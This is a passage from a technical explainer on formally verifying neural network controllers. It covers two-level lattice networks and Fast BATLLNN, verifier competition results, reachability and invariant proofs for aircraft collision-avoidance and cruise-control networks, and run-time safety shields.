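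The weights in the first layer are (0, 0), (1, −1), (7/3, −2) and (0, 0), and the biases are 1/2, 1, 1 and 1. Substituting them into the later stages leaves four ReLUs:

r₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

r₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − (7/3)x₁)

r₃ = max(0, r₁ − r₂)

r₄ = max(0, 1/2 − r₁ + r₃)

and the output is y = 1/2 + r₄. For the input (1/8, 1/2), the ReLUs output 3/8, 17/24, 0 and 1/8, so y is 5/8, as before.

### Checking a TLL network in polynomial time

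In an ordinary deep network, each linear piece depends on which of the neurons are on, so the pieces can't be read directly from the weights. A TLL network has its linear pieces in the first layer, so verification only has to determine which inputs each one applies to.

To answer it, Ferlez and Shoukry use cells like those in Ovchinnikov's proof, within which the linear functions never change order. Their algorithm has four steps:

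1. For every pair of linear functions, find the hyperplane where they are equal. There are up to N(N − 1)/2 of these.
2. List the cells into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. A known search algorithm does this by moving from cell to neighbouring cell, with linear programs to find the neighbours.
3. In each cell, every minimum and maximum selects the same function throughout. Follow the order through the selector sets to find the function that reaches the output.
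4. Solve one linear program per output constraint to see whether that function violates it anywhere in the cell.

For E, the constants ℓ₁ and ℓ₄ are different, so only five of the six pairs give a line. These lines cut the input square into six cells, although E has only four regions. The two extra cells arise because ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ cross inside region B and ℓ₂ and ℓ₄ cross inside region D, and neither crossing affects the output.

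With one output and n inputs, the running time grows at most in proportion to

M · N²ⁿ⁺³ / n!

multiplied by the time for one linear program. The theorem holds the number of inputs, the number of outputs, the input set and the output constraints fixed, and lets only the network grow. Doubling both N and M multiplies the bound by 256 for two inputs and by 16,384 for five, even before counting the larger linear programs. Each extra input raises the exponent of N by two.

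Ferlez and Shoukry ran the algorithm on random networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions. The time to list the cells grew polynomially, tracking the number of cells almost exactly. But the largest networks took hundreds or thousands of seconds, which is slow for functions this small.

### How Fast BATLLNN avoids most of the cells

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) gains speed by accepting only box-shaped output limits, where each output has its own fixed lower and upper limit. The input set can still be any convex polytope. Since no limit involves more than one output, the tool can check each output separately, and can also check its upper and lower limits separately.

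An upper limit b fails only if all the functions in some group exceed b at the same input. One linear program per group can test this, with up to N more to settle cases where a function exactly equals b. The tool doesn't need to list any cells, so the number of linear programs doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

A lower limit a fails at an input where every group contains at least one function below a. The order of the functions no longer matters, only which of them are below a, and this changes only on the N hyperplanes where ℓᵢ = a. The tool therefore lists the cells of this smaller arrangement. For N = 64, the largest possible numbers of cells are:

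| Inputs | Cells from comparing every pair (2,016 hyperplanes) | Cells from comparing with the limit (64 hyperplanes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,033,137 | 2,081 |
| 5 | about 280 trillion | 8,303,633 |

(The first arrangement always has somewhat fewer cells than this, because its hyperplanes come from the same 64 functions and are not independent.)

One example is the claim that E is at least 3/4 whenever x₂ − x₁ is at most 1/4. Only ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ can cross 3/4, on the lines x₂ = x₁ + 1/4 and x₂ = (7/6)x₁ + 1/8. The first line is the edge of the permitted inputs, and the second divides them into two cells. In both cells, ℓ₂ and ℓ₄ are at least 3/4, so no function in the group {2, 4} is below the limit and the claim is true.

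The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is no surprise after the 3SAT example for lower limits.

Anyone reimplementing the lower-limit check should work from the paper's equations rather than its printed pseudocode, which seems to report a violation only if a single function below the limit belongs to every group. For E and a limit of 3/4 on the whole square, the pseudocode would miss the violation at (0, 1), where the output is 1/2 but no function is in all three groups. The released program presumably works differently, since it gave no wrong answers in two competitions.

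Box limits are enough for ACAS Xu property 1 but not for property 3, which compares the scores with each other. A designer could instead train the network to output four differences, the score for clear of conflict minus each of the other scores. Property 3 then requires the largest difference to be positive. The maximum of four TLL networks is a TLL network with four times as many functions and groups, so this requirement is a lower limit on a single output.

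### The test bench and the competitions

Ferlez and colleagues compared Fast BATLLNN with three general verifiers on 240 random TLL networks. Each network had two inputs, one output, between 8 and 64 linear functions, and as many groups as functions. Each query tested whether the output stayed above or below a random limit for all inputs between −2 and 2. Each tool had 300 seconds per query.

| Tool | Queries solved | Fast BATLLNN's average speed advantage on 4 cores | On 24 cores |
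| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times | 435 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times | 1,370 times |

Fast BATLLNN needed 17 seconds on four cores for all 240 queries. The claim that it is more than 400 times faster than its nearest competitor comes from the comparison with nnenum on 24 cores.

The experiment compared a tool built for TLL networks with general-purpose tools, and ran them all only on TLL networks. It therefore does not show that a TLL network is quicker to verify than an ordinary network trained for the same task. The general-purpose tools were also at a disadvantage because most of them could not read a network with parallel branches. Ferlez and colleagues had to merge the branches into fully connected layers padded with zeros, which they call "highly sub-optimal".

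Ferlez later submitted these networks as a benchmark to the annual verifier competition, where the gap was smaller. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), Fast BATLLNN solved all 32 queries and was fastest or tied for fastest on each, but the general verifiers α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet also solved all 32. The scoring counted any time below one second as one second, which hides part of any speed advantage. The next year, Fast BATLLNN, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT received full marks, while nnenum solved 18 queries, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023).

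The general tools had more time in the competition, about 11 minutes per query on average, and some of them used GPUs. Their teams could also tune them for the benchmark. Still, the results weaken the case for a specialized verifier for small problems like these. A specialized verifier remains useful when another program has to call it thousands of times, or when a guaranteed limit on running time matters more than typical speed.

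Ferlez and colleagues also tried networks with up to 30 inputs and 64 linear functions, and none of the queries reached the five-minute time limit. This doesn't show that the method copes with many inputs, because 64 hyperplanes in 30 dimensions can produce more than six quintillion cells, which no computer could list in that time. Checking an upper limit doesn't involve the cells, and a false lower limit can be disproved in one of the first cells. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random generator also stopped producing harder networks beyond some number of inputs. With 15 inputs and more linear functions, some queries timed out.

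### Exact reachable sets for linear systems

A network that is linear on each cell is easy to combine with a linear model of a vehicle. Suppose that x lists the n quantities that describe the vehicle's state, and that the state one time step later is

Ax + Bu

where A and B are fixed matrices and the network chooses the control u from x. Within one cell u is a linear function of x, so the next state is too, and the possible next states form another polytope. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, prove that the exact set of possible next states is a union of such polytopes, and that a computer can find all of them in time polynomial in the size of the network.

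The number of state quantities, n, is again fixed, and this matters even more than before because the bound includes the factor (mN) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, where m is the number of controls. The exponent is 8 for two state quantities and 64 for five. It comes from the elimination method that computes the inequalities for each new polytope. An engineer who needs only the smallest box around the next states can skip the elimination and solve 2n linear programs per cell instead.

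The exact result covers a single step. The next step starts from a union of many polytopes, and their number can multiply again with every further step. For longer runs, Ferlez and Shoukry built L-TLLBox, which encloses the states in a box after each step. It uses Fast BATLLNN to find limits on the control over a cube of states. If the limits are too far apart, it halves the edges of the cube and repeats this on the 2ⁿ smaller cubes.

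One experiment ran L-TLLBox and NNV on 40 random TLL networks, each controlling a random linear system with two state variables for three time steps. Each tool had up to four days per problem on one processor core. L-TLLBox finished all 40, while NNV finished the ten smallest and one of the next size up. On that last problem, L-TLLBox took 25 seconds and NNV took about 39 hours. L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so its results were tighter in some cases and looser in others.

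The Lipschitz constant (the greatest rate at which the output can change) is also easy to bound for a TLL network, unlike for general ReLU networks. At every input, the output of a TLL network equals one of the functions in its first layer, so it cannot change faster than the steepest of them. If every function appears somewhere in the output, this limit is exact. For E, the steepest function is ℓ₃, so the output changes by at most 7/3 + 2 = 13/3 times the largest change in either input. With this limit, a finite number of tests can prove bounds on the output everywhere. On a grid with spacing 0.01, every input is within 0.005 of a grid point in each coordinate, so 10,201 tests determine E everywhere to within 0.022.

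### Converting, sizing and training

The main drawback of the TLL form is its size. The test networks have 4N² neurons, or 256 for N = 8 and 16,384 for N = 64. If each of the 1,852 regions in Preto and Finger's 50-neuron network needed its own linear function and its own group, the equivalent TLL network would have about 13.7 million ReLUs.

A specialised verifier doesn't need these ReLUs, because the linear functions and selector sets fully define the function the network computes. The largest TLL networks in the 2023 competition have 67 million parameters, but 64 selector sets and 192 coefficients determine all of them. The aircraft's software could also evaluate the maximums and minimums without the ReLUs.

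The main obstacle to conversion is finding the functions and sets. The known method starts from a list of the deep network's regions. That list is already enough to check a single property, so conversion makes sense only if the engineer expects to run many queries afterwards. Ferlez and colleagues do not address conversion, although they think the fast verification is very likely worth the extra size.

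Starting with a TLL network is more natural. Ferlez and Shoukry introduced the architecture in 2020 together with AReN, a method for choosing its size. AReN is for linear systems under model predictive control, where a computer repeatedly plans a few steps ahead by minimising a quadratic cost under linear constraints, then carries out the first step. The best control is then a piecewise-linear function of the state. AReN computes an upper bound on the number of linear pieces and uses it to choose the size of a network that can reproduce the controller exactly. This guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A collision-avoidance table comes from a different kind of optimisation, so a designer would have to find the right size by trial and error.

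During training, gradient descent can adjust the linear functions but not the selector sets, which are discrete, so the designer has to fix the sets beforehand. At almost every input, only one linear function determines the output, so each training example adjusts only that function. A function that never determines the output is never adjusted.

The speed and reachability experiments with TLL networks all used random weights, so they didn't measure accuracy. The closest evidence comes from the min-max models that Anderson and colleagues trained for handwritten digits and a braking controller, and neither task is demanding. The digit models had many inputs, but they needed only a lower limit, which is the easy direction to check for a min-max form. A designer who needs a limit in only one direction can avoid the exponential growth by choosing the form that makes that direction easy, but if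 both limits are needed, one of the two checks is hard.

Suppose a TLL design for ACAS Xu used about 13,000 coefficients, as many as one of the existing networks has parameters. Each linear function of the five inputs has six coefficients, so each of the five scores would have about 430 functions. Checking a lower limit on one score could then involve up to 120 billion cells. The small input box of a typical property would exclude many of them, but general verifiers already answer the queries about the existing networks in seconds, so the TLL form would have to be much more compact to offer a practical advantage.

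### Training ordinary networks for verification

A less drastic option is to train an ordinary network to have fewer unstable neurons. The designer adds a penalty to the training objective for each such neuron, computed over small boxes around the training inputs. A verifier may have to check about a trillion cases with 40 unstable neurons, but at most about a million with 20.

A related method penalises wide interval bounds on the outputs. Brix and colleagues describe two image networks in the 2023 competition, one of which was trained with a small penalty of this kind. It classified 62% of unaltered images correctly and the other 60%, but the two also differed in depth and other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy.

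Pruning removes neurons from a trained network. Within a given input set, an engineer can delete a neuron that is always off, or merge one that is always on into the next layer, without changing any output. Removing other neurons changes the function, so the engineer has to verify the pruned network and install that version in the aircraft.

These methods suit image networks better than the TLL form does, because they work with standard architectures and verifiers. They don't guarantee fast verification, and a neuron that is stable around the training inputs may be unstable elsewhere. The penalty also can't be too strong, because a network whose neurons are all stable over the whole input range is a single linear function, and linear regression failed to approximate the ACAS Xu table.

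## From one advisory to a whole encounter or drive

A collision-avoidance system issues a new advisory every second, and both aircraft move between one advisory and the next. Whether they stay apart therefore depends on a sequence of network outputs that can last for minutes. The queries in the previous sections, including the ten ACAS Xu properties, each concern a single output. A proof about the whole encounter must also describe how the aircraft fly, how the pilot responds and what the sensors measure.

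### How a sequence of advisories can go wrong

Bak and Tran found several near collisions in simulated encounters with the ACAS Xu networks. In one, a tail chase that would have ended safely without the system, the ownship is moving away from the intruder's straight path when the system commands a turn back into that path.

In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle θ jumps from −π to π, so a tiny movement changes this network input by its full range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

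Late responses cause a different problem, in which the system keeps reversing its advice. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older advisory climbs instead and passes above the intruder, so the system now advises a climb. Julian and Kochenderfer found that if the pilot stays a few seconds behind, these reversals can continue until the aircraft nearly collide. Sensor errors could also keep the advice alternating. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, their HorizontalCAS system could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn in many situations.

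### The closed loop and three ways to prove it safe

A *closed loop* is a controller and a vehicle that repeatedly affect each other. Let sₖ be the state after k seconds, including the positions and velocities of both aircraft. One step of the loop is

aₖ = advisory of the network for aₖ₋₁, applied to the measurement of sₖ

sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ)

where F describes the motion of the aircraft and wₖ stands for everything the designer doesn't control, such as the pilot's exact acceleration or a turn by the intruder. The system is safe if no permitted start and no permitted sequence of w leads to an unsafe state.

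*Forward reachability* begins with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state possible one second later, then two seconds later, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last second computed. If the set stops changing, the system is safe at all later times.

*Backward reachability* starts from the unsafe states, computes which states could have come one second before them, and repeats the step. If the search finds no more predecessors before it reaches a permitted starting state, the system is safe. If it reaches one, the chain of states describes a possible collision.

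An *invariant* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If the set contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for unlimited time. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that one step of the loop takes every state in the set to a state in the set. Finding such a set is the hard part. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take invariants from existing work on control and check the network against them.

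The aircraft studies all make favourable assumptions about the encounter:

| Study | Intruder | Ownship and pilot | Sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | Flies level | Accelerates within set limits, up to 3 seconds late in one test | Exact |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | Flies straight at 185 ft/s | Flies at 200 ft/s and turns at a fixed rate for each advisory | Exact, except in one test with 5% error |
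| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu networks | Flies straight at a constant speed of up to 1,200 ft/s | Flies at a constant 100 to 1,200 ft/s and turns exactly as advised, at once | Exact |
| Teuber and colleagues, vertical networks | Flies level | Responds as in an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues | Exact |

A collision found under such assumptions is serious because the system fails even when everyone behaves predictably. A safety proof under the same assumptions is a weaker result because it doesn't cover an intruder that manoeuvres.

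### Forward reachability for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the space of encounters into small boxes called cells. For each cell and each network, the verifier ReluVal determines which advisories the network can give for at least one point in the cell. The program then works forward one second at a time. It moves every cell in the current set under each of its possible advisories and adds to the next set every cell that the result touches.

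For VerticalCAS, the state consists of the intruder's relative height, the ownship's vertical speed, the time until horizontal separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The analysis uses 653,600 cells and 52.5 million ReluVal queries, which took 5.5 processor-hours. When horizontal separation is lost, the aircraft are still at least 390 feet apart vertically, well above the 100-foot threshold for a near midair collision. The intruder might then continue alongside at the same speed, so the analysis continues until the reachable set stops changing, 29 seconds later.

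These figures assume that a pilot told to climb accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared. Allowing the acceleration to vary by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction reduces the smallest separation to 101 feet, and the proof still holds. The proof fails when the allowed variation is 6, but this doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the computed sets also contain states the real system cannot reach.

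The same deviation of 5 allows accelerations of up to 8 feet per second squared after "clear of conflict", but the model behind the lookup table allows 10.7. A worst-case proof treats every permitted manoeuvre as if it could happen at any time, so it has to exclude some that are rare but possible. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead assigns probabilities to the motion of the aircraft in a VerticalCAS-type system, so its guarantees are probabilistic and depend on the accuracy of those probabilities.

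With a pilot delay of three seconds, the original VerticalCAS system could reverse its advice repeatedly, and near collisions became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that continues the previous advisory whenever the system would reverse for a second time, and the proof then succeeded.

Analysing HorizontalCAS took much more computation, with 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. The analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet, and the reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after vertical separation was lost. But even a slight uncertainty in the turn rates made a near collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the lookup table and retrained the networks, which made them alert more often. The new networks were safe with a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second in both aircraft's turn rates. By comparison, the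 intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second in the model used to build the original table.

No proof succeeded when both aircraft had the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this partly to approximation errors, but an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can also chase it, and no advisory system can guarantee safety against such an intruder.

They also used the method to determine how late the system can safely start to react, for example when it is first avoiding another aircraft. The encounter stays safe if the intruder is initially outside a circle with a radius of 6,800 feet, centred 4,800 feet ahead of the ownship. With a radius of 6,000 feet and a centre 4,000 feet ahead, the analysis reached a near collision. Outside the larger circle, the network's earlier decisions don't affect safety, so future analyses could use coarser cells there.

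### Backward search on the ACAS Xu networks

The forward analysis of HorizontalCAS covers one speed for each aircraft. To cover the full speed ranges of the larger ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran round positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps before each network receives them. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the network on each one instead of analysing its layers. The method does not depend on the network's size or activation functions, but it is practical only with few inputs.

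The search works as follows:

1. Divide the near-collision states (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into small polytopes.
2. For each polytope and each possible last advisory, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so the result is exact.
3. The earlier set overlaps a number of rounded states. Run the networks for all five possible previous advisories on each of them, and keep only the parts where the output is the advisory that led to the collision.
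4. Repeat from the remaining parts until none is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the range of the system.
5. If the search gets that far, run the encounter forward again with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft don't nearly collide, halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one. A safe result for the rounded system does not extend to the original, which can give a different advisory between the rounded values. A manufacturer could make the result apply by including the rounding step in the aircraft's software, but the advice would be slightly worse. Their analysis also checks for collisions only once per second, although they describe how to extend it to the time in between.

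Steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave about 1.27 million starting polytopes. The program usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in these encounters. Many failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory as remedies.

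They then restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the position and speed steps. They proved the rounded system safe under these conditions, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. With the ownship between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system. The proof covers only a narrow range of speeds and excludes the slow aircraft that most need the system to work.

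For comparison, they simulated 150 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same height, in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions, and the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in any of them. The backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights, only about one batch in 14 contained a near collision. The simulations alone would have shown that the system is unsafe, but not that it can also fail at much higher speeds.

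At the two fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, the search proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, using at most about 2.2 processor-hours. The forward method took 227 processor-hours on smaller networks, but it analyses the actual networks, without rounding their inputs, and can include pilot delays and inexact turns.

### Invariants and unlimited time

Teuber and colleagues explain their method with a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and c the speed at which the gap is shrinking. If the rear car brakes with a deceleration of B, the gap shrinks by another c²/(2B) before it stops shrinking. The rear car can therefore still avoid a collision if

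p > 0 and p ≥ c²/(2B)

This set is the invariant. The controller makes a decision at least every T seconds, and after each decision the state must still be in the set when the next one is due. Full braking always achieves this. Keeping the current speed is allowed only if

p − cT > c²/(2B)

The experiment uses B = 100 and T = 0.1, so a car closing at a speed of 60 needs a gap of 18 to brake in time. It may keep its speed only if the gap is greater than 24. Between 18 and 24, the controller has to slow the car.

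A *control envelope* lists the actions allowed in each state. An engineer proves once, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that any controller that follows the envelope avoids collisions forever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs and a vehicle's differential equations together. The method VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a query for a state in the invariant where the network's output is not allowed. This query is about the network alone, so the verifier never has to compute the car's path. If the query is unsatisfiable, the proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

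An ordinary verifier accepts only linear constraints, so it can't handle the c² term in this query. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem by using linear bounds to approximate the region where each advisory is safe. Reluplex then found thousands of unsafe advisories in the paper's networks.

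Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' method, also starts with linear approximations but corrects for their errors. When the linear verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic takes the whole region of inputs around it on which the network is linear. An SMT solver checks whether any input in that region violates the original, curved constraints. This check is manageable because it has only as many variables as the network has inputs. Mosaic also splits complicated conditions in a way that avoids repeated work. In the aircraft study, it needed about 19,000 linear queries, where a straightforward expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

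That study used vertical-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each and an envelope proved by Jeannin and colleagues. It covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the near collision. Each previous advisory has its own network:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
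| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |
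| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network advises a strong descent right after a climb advisory, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The positive result for "do not climb" also required the exact check, because linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

The safe results for two networks do not show that the whole system is safe, because a different network makes the next decision after each change of advisory, so all of the networks would have to pass. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories and has no result for the network that is active when an encounter begins. A system that never alerts would not violate the checked property. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

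These results are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. Their networks were smaller, and they considered only states reachable from a normal start 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, or from an intruder entering far above or below. The invariant includes every state from which a collision is still avoidable, even states that earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft out of. An invariant check is therefore stricter, and a violation may occur in a state that the aircraft never reach in flight.

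### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

Verification tools for closed loops have a separate annual competition from those for single network outputs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) presents the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks.

One benchmark is a short VerticalCAS encounter. The intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four speeds, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools simplify the pilot's behaviour to either a medium acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

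| Initial descent | Medium acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

Each result took less than half a second. The violations are less alarming because the requirement concerns only height, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends. The two fastest descents also can't meet the requirement under any advisory. At a descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, the ownship still loses 29.5 feet during two seconds of the strongest upward acceleration in the model (10.7 feet per second squared), so if it starts 129 feet above the intruder, the separation falls to 99.5 feet. The test at 22.5 feet per second is the most informative because its outcome depends on how the pilot responds.

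### Cars, robots and growing errors

The other benchmarks include several ground vehicles. The table adds three other systems that show where the tools have difficulty:

| System | State variables | Time between decisions | Horizon | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | Proved by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
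| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | Proved by CROWN-Reach in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | Proved by all four tools in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | Proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | Not proved |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | Proved by CORA in 227 s, for a smaller set of starts |

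(The tool immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems.)

In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car, and the network has five layers of 20 neurons. The proof covers only five seconds, in which the front car slows from 32 to about 23, so it does not cover braking to a standstill.

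Teuber and colleagues verified their own cruise control networks, with 128 and 256 ReLUs, over an unlimited time horizon. Verification took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation, and either proved safety or found all counterexample regions. However, they assume that the front car never brakes and that the rear car's acceleration changes instantly.

The spacecraft and the cart are difficult because forward reachability encloses the possible states in a simpler set at every step. Each enclosure adds some states that the system can't reach, and the next step includes them in its calculation. Suppose an aircraft turns by 3 degrees per second, and each second a verifier stores the possible positions of an intruder, as seen from that aircraft, as an upright square. After one second the true set is a square tilted by 3 degrees, and the smallest upright square around it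 is cos 3° + sin 3° = 1.051 times as wide. After a full circle, which takes 120 seconds, the true set is as large as at the start, but the computed square is 1.051¹²⁰, or about 390, times as wide.

The network makes the growth worse because a larger set of states allows more outputs, which enlarge the next set further. Julian and Kochenderfer's method has the same weakness, since it assumes that any advisory that occurs somewhere in a cell can occur everywhere in it. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the docking benchmark, simulated paths looked stable while CORA's computed set exploded. They attribute this benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition. For the cart, they suspect the high frequency of decisions. The cart benchmark has 500 decisions in ten seconds, while the cruise control benchmark has only 50.

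As with queries about a single output, splitting the starting set reduces the error. CROWN-Reach divided the robot's starting positions into 640 boxes and the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024. A verifier can also reduce the error by storing each later state as a formula in the starting state, plus a small error, instead of as a separate box. In the turning example, the formulas would describe a square that has only rotated. CROWN-Reach combines such formulas for the vehicle's motion with linear bounds for the network.

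Training can also make a controller easier to verify. The robot's second network was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed only 25 boxes for this network, and CORA's time fell from 412 to 2.3 seconds.

Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. The tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026 solved essentially the same problems each year, although JuliaReach became two to three times as fast on several of them. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and most of the starting sets are small. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the car's starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction on a route of about ten units.

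### Laser scanners and cameras

The controllers in these benchmarks receive positions and speeds directly. Verifying a robot that steers by a laser scanner or a camera also requires a model of what the sensor measures in each position. Without one, the verifier can't map the states it has computed to network inputs.

For a laser scanner (LiDAR), this model can be simple. A beam leaves the robot at position q in a fixed direction u and hits a flat wall on which n·q′ = d for every point q′. The measured distance is

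r = (d − n·q)/(n·u)

which is a linear function of q. If the wall is at x = 10 and the beam meets it at an angle such that n·u = 1/2, for instance, the distance is 20 − 2x. The formula changes only when the beam begins to hit a different wall. A designer can therefore divide the floor into regions in which each beam hits the same wall. Within each region, the scanner acts like an extra linear layer in front of the network, and the query is about the robot's position instead of hundreds of separate distances. If the robot turns, u changes too and the formula is no longer linear.

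Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) used regions of this kind to verify a LiDAR-guided robot among obstacles with flat sides. According to Bukhari and colleagues, the method reduces the robot's movement to a finite set of abstract states and then checks which ones the robot can reach. If no path leads from the starting states to an obstacle, the robot is safe. The model assumes a known map and a scanner that always measures the correct distance. Bukhari and colleagues also mention a benchmark by Ivanov and colleagues with a small racing car, where faulty LiDAR measurements in the real environment were a major limitation.

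A camera is harder to model. As the camera moves, the edge of an object crosses from one pixel to the next, and the brightness of both pixels changes depending on texture, lighting and the lens. Habeeb and colleagues, also cited by Bukhari and colleagues, group positions into "image-invariant regions", so that the analysis can follow the vehicle from region to region instead of from point to point. They also collect unsafe paths and use them to retrain the controller. Another option is to train a second network that generates the camera image from the position, and to verify the two networks together. A proof of this kind covers only the images that the camera model can produce, so it doesn't apply to glare or a wet road if the model never shows them.

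Bukhari and colleagues did not attempt a closed-loop proof for their LEGO track robot, and one would probably have failed because the bounds from their local check were very loose. A proof using those bounds would have to allow for almost any steering at each step, so the computed set of reachable positions would soon extend beyond the track.

### Run-time shields

When a proof fails, the designer can keep the network and check its output while the vehicle is moving. A *run-time shield* compares each proposed action with an envelope of actions known to be safe, and substitutes a fallback action if the proposed one is outside it. Only the envelope and the fallback action need a proof, so the network can be of any size or type.

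The tool ModelPlex can generate a shield's test from a proved control envelope. In the car example with a closing speed of 60 and a gap of 20, keeping the current speed requires a gap of more than 24, so the shield would reject that decision and brake instead. VerSAILLE applies the same test to every state before the vehicle is used. A network that passes would never trigger the shield as long as the model and measurements are correct.

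A shield can also be limited to the situations in which the network is known to fail. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the counterexample regions from Mosaic to create a fallback controller or retrain the network. The rule against repeated reversals in VerticalCAS is also a simple shield. It shows that the proof must include the shield, because overriding an advisory changes all the later states, which may no longer be safe.

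The safety rule can also be part of the network. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) constructs a predictor for collision avoidance that can't issue an "unsafeable" advisory. Like an invariant, the rule keeps the system out of states where no later choice can guarantee safety. In the experiments, this predictor was as accurate as an unconstrained network.

A shield needs a safe action for every state in which it might have to intervene, and a slow aircraft with a fast intruder close behind may not have one. A shield that intervenes too early also removes the advantage of using a network, which is supposed to balance safety against discomfort or unnecessary alerts. Unless the shield has its own sensors, it depends on the same measurements as the network, so a car that measures a gap of 30 when the true gap is 20 will pass the shield's test and keep its speed.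 The designer can allow for a known maximum error by testing the smallest gap consistent with the measurement, but this makes the car brake earlier every time. Despite these limits, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes such safeguards as a way to certify neural networks.

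## When a reported proof can be wrong

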